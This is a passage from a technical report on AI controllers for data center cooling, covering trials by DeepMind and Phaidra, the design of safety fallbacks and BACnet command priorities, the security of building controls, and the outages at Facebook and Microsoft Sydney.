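Limits that were reasonable separately could also conflict. In some five-minute cycles, no candidate satisfied all the action constraints, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which ones were necessary. They found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the ordinary rules. Several times, the rules had chosen a setting that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. These errors were easy to find because they made the AI too cautious. A missing limit is harder to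 find, since the plant may run well until a situation arises where the limit is needed.

The trials therefore depended heavily on people who knew the plants. Their knowledge was used to define the limits and the rule for running chillers, and the engineers needed it to test the networks and spot sensors that were stuck or used the wrong units. Luo and colleagues concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without significant changes, and they hoped to reduce the engineering needed at each new site.

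The long-term effect on staff skills is unclear. The trials lasted three months each, the ordinary rules still ran the plant on alternate days, and nobody measured the managers' skills. Writing down 83 limits preserves some knowledge that might otherwise be lost when a manager retires, but the limits cover normal operation and would be little help to someone restarting a tripped chiller. The managers could also recognize a bad situation because they had run the plant themselves. A successor who has mostly watched the AI may be less able to notice that a limit is missing or out of date.

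### Later tests in data centers

BCOOLER learned partly by experimenting on the plant it controlled, and later data center projects have mostly tried to avoid that. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller for airflow setpoints that was trained in a simulator because learning on the live system might break service requirements or temperature limits.

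Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that simulators are too inaccurate for training a controller, and train only on a site's past records. They tested their controller during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China, which ran a large video-sharing website. The operator first let it control four of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units (the equivalent of room air handlers) in each room, then six, and finally all of them.

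Over more than 2,000 hours, the controller improved the efficiency of these units by 14% to 21% with no temperature violations. The efficiency measure is the units' energy use divided by the servers', which excludes the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the cold water. In one test of Room A, the servers drew about 578 kW and the air-cooling units about 20 kW. At the earlier ratio, the units would have drawn about 25 kW, so the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' power. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the water arriving at the units, which suggests that the controller wasn't just shifting energy use to the chilled-water system.

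The comparison is less careful than the one in DeepMind's trials. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from comparing a few days in October and November with parts of two days in May. A 14-day test of the AI also took place entirely before the 14 days of conventional control it was compared with. But efficiency improved soon after the AI took over, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The operator, Global Data Solutions, employs several of the paper's authors and helped fund the research.

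Unlike BCOOLER, which filters out risky actions, the controller learns to avoid high temperatures. During training, it loses reward when the temperature in the cold aisle, where servers draw in air, approaches or exceeds 25 °C. The lack of violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging, but that is only about 83 days. If violations occurred independently and at a constant rate, a clean record of that length would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 28 days, and a data center needs a much lower rate.

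Zhan and colleagues' software also works at a lower level than a supervisory controller. It sets fan speeds and valve positions directly, in place of the units' PID loops, so those loops no longer correct the temperature between its decisions. To avoid sudden movements, it averages its latest output with the previous four. It makes a decision every five minutes, so a fifth of a sudden change takes effect at once and the rest over the next 20 minutes.

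Other recent projects have not controlled a live facility. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 4.09% in a digital twin, a computer model of a facility calibrated with that facility's data, though its abstract describes the savings as coming from a real-world data center cooling system. The twin's average error in predicting the plant's power was 1.86%, nearly half the size of the largest saving. Some of that error probably affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out, but only a live test could confirm the result.

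Their design would test every proposed action in the twin, and an expert could then approve, change or reject it before it went to the plant. This would restore the human check that Google removed in 2018, along with much of the work that Google's operators had complained about. Zhang and colleagues want the check partly because operators are losing confidence in AI. They cite surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

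There is less evidence for liquid cooling. According to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), researchers have often tested learned controllers on air-cooled facilities rather than on supercomputers cooled by warm water. The simulations in *LC-Opt* show why energy savings should be judged alongside temperature. Standard rules kept the simulated servers in their ideal temperature range 77% of the time. A learned controller that couldn't adjust the coolant valves used 13% less power to cool the servers, but kept them in range only 65% of the time. With control of the valves, it used 10% less power than the rules and kept the servers in range as often as the rules did.

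Ali and colleagues are running their current hotel controller in shadow mode on 104 units, which means that it calculates valve positions but never sends them. If it did send them, fixed limits that it can't learn to loosen would allow a valve to move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. They replayed 60 days of records and showed that the controller was fit to take over. They couldn't show that it would do better than the existing controls, because the records contain only the results of what those controls did. They plan to test that in a live pilot.

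## CoreWeave and the commercial use of AI cooling control

Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy team and co-wrote both of Google's announcements, is now chief executive and a co-founder of Phaidra, a Seattle company that sells AI control for cooling systems. GeekWire reports that DeepMind alumni lead the company, which launched in 2019, has raised $120 million and has roughly 90 employees. One of its earlier products worked much like Google's controller. Phaidra says that at a Merck pharmaceutical site in Pennsylvania, its cloud service calculates setpoints and sends them directly to the local BMS.

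Phaidra's best-known data center customer is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. Phaidra's software controls the coolant distribution units (CDUs) for CoreWeave's liquid-cooled racks instead of the chillers. It is meant first to keep the coolant temperature steady when the computing load jumps. Any energy savings come later, from running warmer water.

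### Why feedback reacts late

Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs working in step, so their power draw rises at the same moment. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes racks that go from 20% to 100% load almost instantly. Phaidra has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but Malik's independent report, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), supports its general account. The report drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts and found that sudden swings in load were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems early.

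A PID loop that measures only coolant temperature responds late to a jump in heat, because the liquid first has to absorb the heat in the cold plates and flow back to the CDU. Once the sensor registers a rise, the controller opens a valve to let in more of the building's water, and the cooler liquid then has to travel back to the racks. Phaidra (2026) puts the delay at three to five minutes. Engineers can't remove it just by making the controller respond more strongly, because a strong response to outdated readings makes the temperature overshoot and oscillate.

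If a CDU serves 1 megawatt of servers and its loop holds 1,000 kilograms of water, a load jump from 30% to 70% adds 400 kilowatts of heat. This warms the loop by about 0.1 °C per second at first, or nearly 6 °C in a minute at that rate. The real rise would slow down, because a heat exchanger transfers more heat as the coolant warms, even if the valve hasn't moved. The three to five minutes is therefore probably the time the loop takes to catch up with the new load, and it already removes some of the extra heat during that time.

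### Rack power as an early signal

A power meter on the rack shows the jump immediately, and nearly all of that electricity is about to become heat. Feed-forward control uses a measurement like this to act before the temperature changes. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the PID controller's output:

$$u = u_{\text{PID}}(e) + k\,P$$

Here $P$ is the rack power and $k$ converts it into a pump speed or valve position. An energy balance gives the flow $\dot m$ that the servers need if the liquid, with specific heat $c$, is to warm by $\Delta T$ as it passes through them:

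$$\dot m = \frac{P}{c\,\Delta T}$$

For a 10 °C rise, the servers in the example need about 7 kilograms of water per second at 300 kilowatts and 17 at 700. A controller that receives the power reading can command the higher flow at once. If $k$ is slightly wrong, the feedback term corrects the remaining error.

Engineers used feed-forward control with fixed formulas long before machine learning. Phaidra's agent instead learns how the loop responds through reinforcement learning, and it sends the CDU new setpoints before the heat fully reaches the coolant. For example, briefly lowering the coolant setpoint would make the CDU let in more building water early. This is still supervisory control, but it works in seconds, whereas Google's controller made a decision every five minutes.

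Rapid swings in AI loads also make cooling harder to control. Malik quotes a power company founder who says half the load of a one-gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. The coolant absorbs much of each short swing, and a controller that responded to every one would wear out the pumps and valves by constantly adjusting them. The agent therefore has to distinguish lasting increases from brief ones. Phaidra has published temperature figures but none for how often the agent adjusts the equipment.

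Malik reports that some operators also smooth the GPUs' power load itself by running dummy calculations, which critics say wastes electricity.

### What the companies tested

Phaidra gave some details of an early test in *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025). Phaidra and the chipmaker NVIDIA tried different designs for the agent on a digital twin of a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's ready-made cluster of AI servers. Phaidra trained the best design further in simulation, then connected it to production NVIDIA systems running live AI work. The test compared three controllers as load rose from 30% to 70%: the existing expert-tuned controls, the agent straight from simulation, and the agent after several hours of learning on the live system. The agent straight from simulation did much better than the existing controls, and the live learning improved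 it further.

The main results came in March 2026. According to Phaidra, the agent reduced temperature overshoot by 75% to 80% compared with "optimally-tuned" PID control and cut the effective response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds. The companies ran A/B tests, which compare two methods under similar conditions, on a DGX SuperPOD that was training language models and on CoreWeave's GB200 NVL72 racks. They were already extending the agent to the rest of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

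These were the companies' own tests of a product they sell, use or promote. Phaidra, NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data center company Applied Digital wrote a white paper on the method, *AI Agents for Liquid-Cooled AI Factories*. Phaidra's announcement of the results doesn't give the length of the tests, the number of load jumps or how much the results varied. The temperatures in its other publications also differ. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, describes spikes of 5 to 6 °C falling to about 1 °C, while Phaidra reported in January that spikes of 3 to 5 °C fell below 0.5 °C across a 100-megawatt cluster. Different sites could explain the gap. The product page is the safer source because the January article is written as an operator's log, a format Phaidra had used in 2024 for entries it called fabricated.

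The improvement is easy to believe, since a controller that can anticipate the load should outperform one that can't. But the PID baseline apparently had no power signal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the AI contributed. A fixed formula like the one above might have achieved much of the same reduction. Comparing the agent with PID plus a simple feed-forward term would show how much the AI adds. The gain from live learning suggests that the agent learned something useful about the particular system, though a formula with a well-tuned $k$ might capture that too.

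The headline result also concerns coolant temperature, while customers care about how much computing they get. Phaidra says that spikes force GPUs to throttle and that the agent prevents this, but its announcement doesn't report how much GPUs throttle with and without the agent. CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* confirms that the company uses AI agents to manage heat, but gives no figures of its own.

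### Warmer water and smaller margins

Operators usually keep coolant colder than the servers need, so that a sudden temperature spike stays below the limit. If the spikes get smaller, operators can run the coolant warmer and use less power for chillers and more for GPUs. Phaidra projects that this could bring in billions of dollars a year at a one-gigawatt site, which explains why an operator would be tempted to raise the coolant temperature as far as the smaller spikes allow. NVIDIA is also moving toward warmer water. Its *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* promotes cooling at 45 °C for the Rubin generation of racks, which have no fans and so depend entirely on liquid.

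The table continues the example of the 1,000-kilogram loop, now at its full load of 1 megawatt. The assumed temperature limit is 45 °C, and the assumed temperature rise during load spikes is 6 °C under PID control and 1 °C with the agent, in line with Phaidra's product page. The last column covers the case where the CDU's pumps keep running but the building's water stops removing heat.

| Coolant setpoint | Peak with the agent | Peak under PID control | Time to 45 °C if the building's water stops |
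|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 40 °C | 45 °C | about 25 seconds |
| 42 °C | 43 °C | 48 °C | about 13 seconds |
| 44 °C | 45 °C | 50 °C | about 4 seconds |

At 39 °C, the agent only adds safety, because PID control can handle the spikes without it. At 44 °C, the hall depends on the agent. If the agent stops, the coolant stays within its limit until the next big training job starts, then goes 5 °C over. The local fallback can no longer handle a normal day's workload, and this is a bigger problem than the lost ride-through time, since staff couldn't respond within 25 seconds either.

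A good fallback would therefore also have to lower the setpoint. This takes time and works only if the plant can make colder water, which a site with few chillers may not manage on a hot day. Alternatively, the software that schedules computing jobs could start them more gradually until the agent is back, but facility staff may not control that software.

Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes the fallback for the company's control system in general. The ordinary sequence of operations stays in place underneath the AI and takes over again if the connection drops or a sensor drifts. Operators also have a kill switch. But the article came out before the tests on liquid-cooled racks, and neither the March announcement nor the CDU product page describes a fallback for the CDUs or a change in water temperature when a fallback takes over.

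The same article recommends starting with tight limits and loosening them as operators become more comfortable with the AI. That is sensible, but a clean record under tight limits is only weak evidence of how the AI will perform under looser ones. Phaidra also expects the need for "over-redundancy" to fall as control improves, and claims in its January log that a site needs less cooling equipment because it no longer has to absorb spikes. Cutting equipment would be harder to undo than raising a setpoint, which operators can reverse in seconds, because they can't add a chiller during an emergency.

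The agent could also hide faults in the cooling equipment and its ordinary controls. According to Phaidra, it adapts to hardware drift and removes the need for constant manual tuning. If it compensates for a clogged heat exchanger or a badly tuned loop, staff may discover the fault only when the agent stops. Periodically switching off AI control, as DeepMind did on alternate days in its building trials, would reveal such faults sooner and give staff some practice with the ordinary CDU controls, but the operator would have to return to colder water on those days.

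### Advice and control at other companies

Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists CoreWeave, Aligned, NVIDIA, Applied Digital, AirTrunk and InfraPartners as companies that have deployed its products. The list is a poor guide to how many plants an AI controls, because Phaidra sells advisory products as well as control products.

Aligned, a data center operator, is deploying Phaidra's Prism across its data centers as a read-only system, according to *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026). Prism collects data from the BMS and the electrical monitoring system, looks for early signs of trouble and answers operators' questions in ordinary language. It can't change setpoints, so staff still decide what to do and carry it out.

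This choice is more cautious for the equipment, but its effect on staff skills is less clear. Prism also helps find the root cause of a fault, which is one of the things staff have to do in a cooling failure. Operators who get used to asking Prism could lose more of the skills they need in an emergency than operators who have an AI choose their setpoints. But a tool that explains its reasoning could also teach new staff faster. Neither Phaidra nor Aligned has published evidence on which effect is larger.

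InfraPartners and Phaidra plan to build both products into InfraPartners' prefabricated data centers and connect them to the BMS. If they do, sites could have AI control from the day they open, and their staff would never have run the plant without it.

NVIDIA's Mission Control software acts on the equipment itself, but it follows policies that people configure in advance. NVIDIA (2026) described in November how the software responds to a coolant leak. Sensing ropes around the racks, and pans inside them, detect the liquid. Depending on the policy, the software can then stop the computing jobs and isolate the affected servers, while the BMS handles the power circuits and cooling valves. A policy takes into account where the leak is and how many devices it affects, and can cover anything from one device to a whole building. A person would struggle to coordinate all this in time. However, if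 the policy is too broad, a false alarm would shut down healthy racks.

CoreWeave has also built a programmable valve assembly called Valvey, which it says monitors flow, temperature, pressure and leaks, and can automatically isolate or shut down one rack without disturbing others on the same loop. Like Mission Control's leak response, Valvey is protective automation, and CoreWeave doesn't claim that it learns.

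Equipment makers are also developing AI control. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a trial, due to start in July 2026, of software that would predict the servers' thermal state and control the cooling to match. NTT Data brings its experience of running data centers, and Daikin makes cooling equipment. Supermicro, the chipmaker AMD and the software company Metrum AI have developed a multi-agent system for data centers, which Supermicro offers as a reference design.

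Direct AI control has therefore spread beyond Google, and at CoreWeave it has moved past the trial stage. It is hard to say how widely it is used, because CoreWeave and Phaidra haven't said how many CDUs the agent runs. The other commercial projects are mostly advisory, rule-based or still in preparation.

### Whether operators trust it

Operators' trust in AI control fell between 2022 and 2024 even as its use spread, according to Uptime Institute surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues. Chatbots became known for confidently stating false things during those years, so some respondents may have been thinking of them rather than cooling controllers. A majority still trusted AI in 2024, and the figures predate the CoreWeave tests. But the drop suggests that hearing more about AI did not simply make operators more comfortable with it.

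Phaidra's *AI controls support AI demand surge* (2024) gives a seller's view of the reasons. Its narrator is a fictional data center operator, though Phaidra says the entries echo its conversations with people in the industry. Some of his colleagues fear for their jobs, or worry that their hard-won knowledge of the plant will lose its value. He comes to support the AI because it frees him from watching screens and leaves more time for maintenance. Phaidra argues elsewhere that much of the energy saving comes from making the decisions operators would make, but at the right moment and more consistently. If so, the colleagues' worry about their knowledge is reasonable, because the software is taking over decisions that operators used to make.

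Trust may matter less where experienced operators are scarce. InfraPartners and Phaidra say that many AI data centers are being built in remote places where experienced workers are hardest to find, and they present AI as a way to expand despite the shortage. A new site there may adopt AI control because it can't hire enough experienced operators, and it would then have few staff able to notice a bad decision by the software or take over from it.

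## Cloud-hosted control and what takes over when it fails

At a site with few experienced operators, a lot depends on what the plant does by itself when the AI stops. Most of the engineering for this is older than AI cooling. *Building Supervisory Control System Having Safety Features* (Endel, Marik and Sharma, 2021) combines several of the usual methods in a design for Honeywell, a maker of building controls, to address customers' frequent worries about running a building's cooling from the cloud. It is a patent application for a system in ordinary buildings and doesn't prove that anyone has installed one.

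### From a remote server to a pump

A cloud-hosted AI might use a site's latest sensor readings to decide to slow a condenser-water pump from 80% to 70% of full speed. It sends the command over the network to the building management system (BMS), which checks it against local limits, as in Google's two-layer verification. The BMS then passes the command to the pump's controller, and a variable-speed drive slows the motor. A flow meter records the result for the AI's next decision. Each of these steps can fail and has its own safeguard.

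| What fails | Main defense | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network link or cloud service | A timer on site returns control to the local rules | Old settings stay in force until the timer runs out |
| Sensor data | Checks on the age, range and rate of change of each reading | A wrong but plausible reading passes |
| AI model | Limits on each setting and on the size of each change | A poor setting within the limits passes |
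| BMS | Equipment controllers continue on their own programs | Staff can't see or command the plant from the BMS screen |
| Pump or chiller | Hard-wired protection stops the machine, and a spare starts | The spare may have the same fault |

In DeepMind's building trials, when a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the software could use an earlier one from within a set period. This avoids handing over control for every small gap, but a long period would hide a failed sensor. Luo and colleagues discovered some data faults only by watching the controller closely or noticing that the plant had dropped out of AI control.

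To guard against a bad model, Endel and colleagues' system returns control to the original rules if the optimizer repeatedly finds no workable solution. A separate set of rules monitors the building's temperatures around the clock and adjusts the setpoints in fixed steps if a temperature goes out of range.

If the BMS fails, the controllers below it have to detect the failure. Schneider Electric's *Program BACnet B3xx controllers to monitor parent BCX1 Online status* (2018) explains how to program small controllers to check whether the larger one above them is online. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes a heating and cooling unit that returns to its "occupied" mode if the building system sends nothing for 15 minutes. This keeps any occupants comfortable, though it wastes energy when the building is empty. A data center can apply the same principle by having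 valves open and fans speed up when their controller loses contact. A patent, *Building System Controller with Multiple Equipment Failsafe Modes*, puts the monitoring controller on a separate circuit board with a different operating system, so that one software fault is less likely to stop both it and the controller it monitors.

Hard-wired protection works regardless of what the software commands. For example, a switch can stop a chiller if too little water flows through it. This protects the chiller but not the servers. If a bad AI setting trips a chiller, the plant has already lost some of its cooling when the local rules take over.

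### How long to wait for a silent controller

In the Honeywell design, the cloud software writes a "1" to a timer in the BMS every five minutes, a signal known as a heartbeat. Each write restarts the timer. If 15 minutes pass without one, the timer's output changes to 0 and switches in the BMS replace the cloud's setpoints with those of the original rules. A cut cable and a crashed server both stop the heartbeat, so the BMS doesn't need to diagnose the fault.

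If the heartbeat interval is $h$ and the timeout is $T$, the delay between losing the link and starting the fallback is

$$T-h \le t \le T$$

or 10 to 15 minutes here. The plant holds the AI's last settings during that time. The local feedback loops still respond to changes in heat, but if the AI also chooses the number of chillers, nothing will start another one. An office can tolerate that. A dense server hall might overheat first, so a high temperature should trigger the fallback too, without waiting for the timer.

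A shorter timeout makes unnecessary handovers more likely. Suppose 1% of heartbeats go missing at random. With 288 a day, a BMS that switched after one missed heartbeat would leave AI control about three times a day. If it waited for three in a row, random losses would cause a handover about once every nine years. Real network faults tend to last longer than one message, so handovers would be more frequent than the second figure suggests, but the reduction is why designers accept some delay.

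A heartbeat also shows only that the software can send a message. A program could keep sending one while its optimizer was stuck on yesterday's data, so it should send the heartbeat only after making a decision from fresh readings. Endel and colleagues also detect commands that never arrived by comparing the setpoint chosen in the cloud with the one in use on site. A mismatch raises a warning and returns the plant to the original rules within about five minutes.

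### Which command wins

Several people and programs may try to control the same machine, such as a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician (OPC Foundation, *Command Prioritization*). BACnet, a widely used communication standard for building controls, resolves such conflicts with a priority array, a list of 16 slots in which slot 1 ranks highest. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, the equipment uses the value in the highest-ranking occupied slot. A program gives up control by writing NULL, which empties its slot. If all 16 are empty, the equipment uses a preset default.

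The table shows how this could work for a chilled-water setpoint. The AI's place at level 10 is an assumption, and the other levels follow the scheme in Beckhoff's *Priority controller*.

| Level | Source of the command | AI in control | After fallback | Operator steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frost protection | empty | empty | empty |
| 8 | Operator at the BMS | empty | empty | 9 °C |
| 10 | AI | 12 °C | empty | 12 °C |
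| 15 | Local rules | 8 °C | 8 °C | 8 °C |
| | **Setpoint in use** | **12 °C** | **8 °C** | **9 °C** |

A value stays in its priority slot until something clears it. If the cloud controller stops sending commands, its last setpoint, say 12 °C, still overrides the local rules, so an on-site timer has to clear the slot. An operator's command can cause the same problem. If an operator sets 9 °C during a fault and forgets to release it, neither the AI nor the fallback can change the setpoint until someone releases it.

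An operator's command doesn't always override the software. Level 6 enforces minimum on and off times, which protect machines from frequent restarts. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) assigns level 7 to a delay for heavy equipment, while Beckhoff uses it for a person at the control cabinet. An operator who uses the BMS to start a chiller, at level 8, may therefore get no response, because a command has no effect while a higher-priority one is active, as Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* adds that users can act only at the levels their privileges allow. Staff need to know these rules before an emergency, especially at a site with equipment from several makers.

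### A handover in the middle of the night

Suppose a hall with 1 megawatt of servers has 50 cubic meters of water in its chilled-water loop. On a cool night, the AI runs one chiller and keeps the water at 12 °C to save energy, while the local rules would keep it at 8 °C.

The link drops at 2:00, just after a heartbeat. The plant's operation doesn't visibly change until 2:15, when the timer expires and the BMS clears the AI's command. If the setpoint then fell straight to 8 °C, the chiller would have to cool all the water in the loop by 4 °C while still removing the servers' heat. Doing this in 10 minutes would take about 1.4 megawatts of extra cooling, more than the servers' entire heat load. The rules might trigger a second chiller to meet the temporary demand, and that chiller would then have to run for its minimum time even after the demand had gone.

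A ramp avoids this. Every few minutes, the local controller moves the current setpoint $s$ toward the rules' value $s_{\text{rules}}$ by no more than a fixed step $\delta$:

$$s_{\text{next}} = s + \max\left(-\delta,\ \min(\delta,\ s_{\text{rules}}-s)\right)$$

With steps of 0.5 °C every five minutes, the setpoint reaches 8 °C at 2:55, and the extra load averages about 350 kilowatts. The ramp has to run on site so that it still works when the cloud link fails. The Honeywell design also limits the size of each step, but it does so in the cloud software. A slow ramp is also wrong if the hall is already warming, so the controller must be able to move faster when temperatures approach their limits.

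If the AI was setting a pump's speed directly, the feedback loop that takes over needs similar care. Its integral term may be left over from different conditions and could make the pump jump from 70% to 40%. To prevent this, the controller first sets the integral term to

$$I = u_{\text{now}} - K_p\,e$$

where $u_{\text{now}}$ is the current output and $K_p\,e$ is the proportional term. If the pump is at 70% and the proportional term is 10%, $I$ is 60%, and the loop starts at exactly 70%. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

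Staff might see a communication alarm on the BMS screen, a notice that the local rules have taken over, and a setpoint that gradually falls. If they don't know about the ramp, they may mistake that fall for a fault and override it. They also have to decide when to return control to the AI. In the Honeywell design, the next heartbeat restarts the timer, so an unreliable link could switch the plant back and forth between AI and local control. Requiring a person to re-enable the AI prevents this and gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong.

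### Faults the fallback can't fix

The local rules usually depend on the same sensors as the AI. If a supply-water sensor sticks at 10 °C while the water warms to 16 °C, both controllers receive a normal reading, so switching from the AI to the rules doesn't help.

Comparing several measurements can reveal the fault. The heat the water carries away should roughly equal the servers' power. If the servers draw 1 megawatt and the water flows at 40 kilograms per second, the return water should be about 6 °C warmer than the supply. If the screen shows a 3 °C difference in steady operation, one of the readings is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, so someone may have to check with a separate thermometer.

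*When Cyber Meets Concrete*, from the consulting firm BRG, describes a fictional attack in which operators see false readings while a server hall overheats. The company in the story then installs temperature sensors that the BMS doesn't control. The servers' own temperature sensors can provide a similar check if facility staff can see their readings.

The fallback also relies on the same pumps, chillers and power supply, so it can't restore a machine that needs repair or a manual reset.

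### When the failed site runs the repair tools

A fallback can depend on the failed system in less obvious ways. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on Facebook's network cut all the connections between its data centers. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug had stopped an audit tool from blocking the command.

Another automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising their location if they can't reach the data centers. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection, because traffic can go elsewhere. But with the whole network down, all the servers stopped advertising at once, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.

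During Facebook's outage, engineers couldn't reach the data centers through the normal network or the out-of-band network meant for emergencies. Without DNS, many of their internal repair tools failed too. Facebook sent people to the sites, where, by its account, strict physical security delayed them. Communications of the ACM reports instead that engineers couldn't enter the data centers. The routers were also hard to modify, even in person. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices because the login system was Facebook's own.

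Restoring the network was also risky. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that a sudden return could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes. The company had practiced large failures in "storm" drills, which helped its engineers bring the load back gradually, but no drill had simulated losing the entire network. Facebook doesn't report a cooling failure, but servers turn the power they use into heat, so the cooling plant has to be ready before tens of megawatts of load return.

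An AI cooling controller that runs on servers in the hall it cools may shut down as the hall overheats. Moving it to another region solves that, but if the network fails, staff may still need it to log in to the building management system (BMS), open the plant-room door or read the emergency operating procedure. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 needed manual repair, according to BRG. An operator can look for dependencies on the network by disconnecting a site from the outside network during a planned test and having staff start a standby pump. Paper procedures, physical keys and local BMS accounts are cheap ways to remove some of them.

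### Cloud or on-site control

An AI that runs on site can make decisions without an outside network connection. This matters most for a controller that responds within seconds, such as Phaidra's CDU agent, because even a short interruption could last through an entire jump in load. Google's five-minute cycle can tolerate more network delay. An on-site controller still needs a heartbeat and a fallback, since its server can crash and its model can be wrong. The site also has to power, cool and maintain that server.

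Cloud hosting lets the supplier monitor many plants, retrain models on large computers and fix software without a site visit. But one bad update could reach many sites at once. A compromise is to train the model in the cloud and run an approved copy on site, installing updates at a few sites first.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, including building management systems. It advises owners to ask whether a product can run on site or without a constant internet connection, to set thresholds for leaving AI control, and to make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual operation. It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators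 notice them. This voluntary advice conflicts with the main attraction of autonomous cooling, which is that nobody has to approve each change.

### Building controls on the public internet

Remote control also gives outsiders a possible way in. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study by the security company TrendAI, found 6,300 building and industrial control devices reachable from the internet that appeared to be within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. BACnet devices made up 58% of them. The locations are unreliable because they come from internet providers' records. About 92% of the devices were mapped to 15 points, all near city centers, and could have been in any building in those areas. The study therefore shows that building controls are often exposed in cities with data centers, but it doesn't establish how many belong to the data centers.

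Another security company, Claroty, studied building management devices in several industries, including data centers. Mitchell (2025), in *Three-quarters of building systems exposed to cyber risks*, reports that over half were insecurely connected to the internet, and that three-quarters of the systems had vulnerabilities that attackers had already used somewhere. Wardon (2025), in *Rising Cybersecurity Risks in Building Management Systems*, instead gives the 75% as the share of 529 organizations that had devices with such vulnerabilities. This is a much weaker claim, since one vulnerable device could be enough to count a whole organization.

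Exposure has been hard to eliminate partly because BACnet's designers wanted equipment from different makers to work together and gave little attention to security. ASHRAE (2019) promotes a newer version, BACnet Secure Connect, which adds encryption and checks the identity of devices. Older equipment needs an upgrade or a secure gateway to benefit. DIVD (2022), a Dutch group that warns owners about exposed systems, recommends giving outside contractors access through a virtual private network (VPN) and keeping the controllers they reach separate from company and control systems.

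CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access into it. That works well for a monitoring tool, but a cloud controller also has to send commands back to the plant. The site can open the connection itself, collect each command and accept only a short list of setpoints within fixed limits. An intruder who took over the cloud software could still waste energy or choose poor settings, but couldn't use that route to switch off every pump.

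## Sydney, 2023: five chillers that did not restart

On August 30, 2023, a voltage sag (a brief drop in supply voltage) stopped chillers at several Microsoft data centers in Sydney. Thirteen of them needed a manual restart, which no fallback rule could perform. By the time staff reached the last five, the water was too hot for the chillers to start, and Microsoft shut down two data halls. The outage affected its Azure cloud customers for up to 46 hours.

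The automation that failed was conventional, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI controlled the plant. The outage is therefore not evidence for or against AI control, but it does show what a manual takeover involves when many machines stop at once.

Microsoft's preliminary and final reviews of the Sydney outage differ over whether the site had enough staff. Microsoft tries to publish a preliminary review within three days of fixing an incident and a final one generally within 14 days (Microsoft, 2024). Most press reports on Sydney rely on the preliminary review. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages* quotes the final review at length, along with a public retrospective in which Microsoft staff discussed the outage.

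### From the sag to the shutdown

According to the final review, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from the site. The voltage sag reached the site at 08:41 UTC (18:41 in Sydney). Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's Asia-Pacific data center operations, said in the retrospective that there were three sags, not one, and that 20 chillers were in a fault state. Some chillers restarted on their own.

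The two halls that Microsoft later shut down shared seven chillers and needed at least four. Five were running when the sag stopped them, and two were on standby. One standby chiller took over. The other restarted automatically but soon went offline again, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft state recent cloud outage recovery was slower then hoped*.

Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* reproduces the preliminary review's timeline, and the final review adds the later times. The arrival on the roof is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog post, DiskMFR's *3 Engineers Fight Server Crisis*.

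| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the sag | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | 0 | The sag stops the chillers |
| 08:43 | 2 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| about 09:40 | about 60 | Staff reach the chillers on the roof |
| 10:30 | 109 | Monitoring detects storage and database failures |
| 11:15 | 154 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | 173 | Staff decide to shut down the two halls |
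| 12:12 | 211 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | 289 | The halls are back within their temperature limits |
| 15:10 | 389 | All the equipment has power again |

Microsoft's descriptions of the shutdown differ slightly. The preliminary review, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*, says thermal warnings from the equipment "directed" a shutdown "by design". The final review says some equipment began shutting down automatically as the halls heated up, and the team on site then shut down the rest remotely. Staff could therefore switch off the servers over the network, although they had to go to the roof for the chillers.

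### Why the chillers wouldn't start

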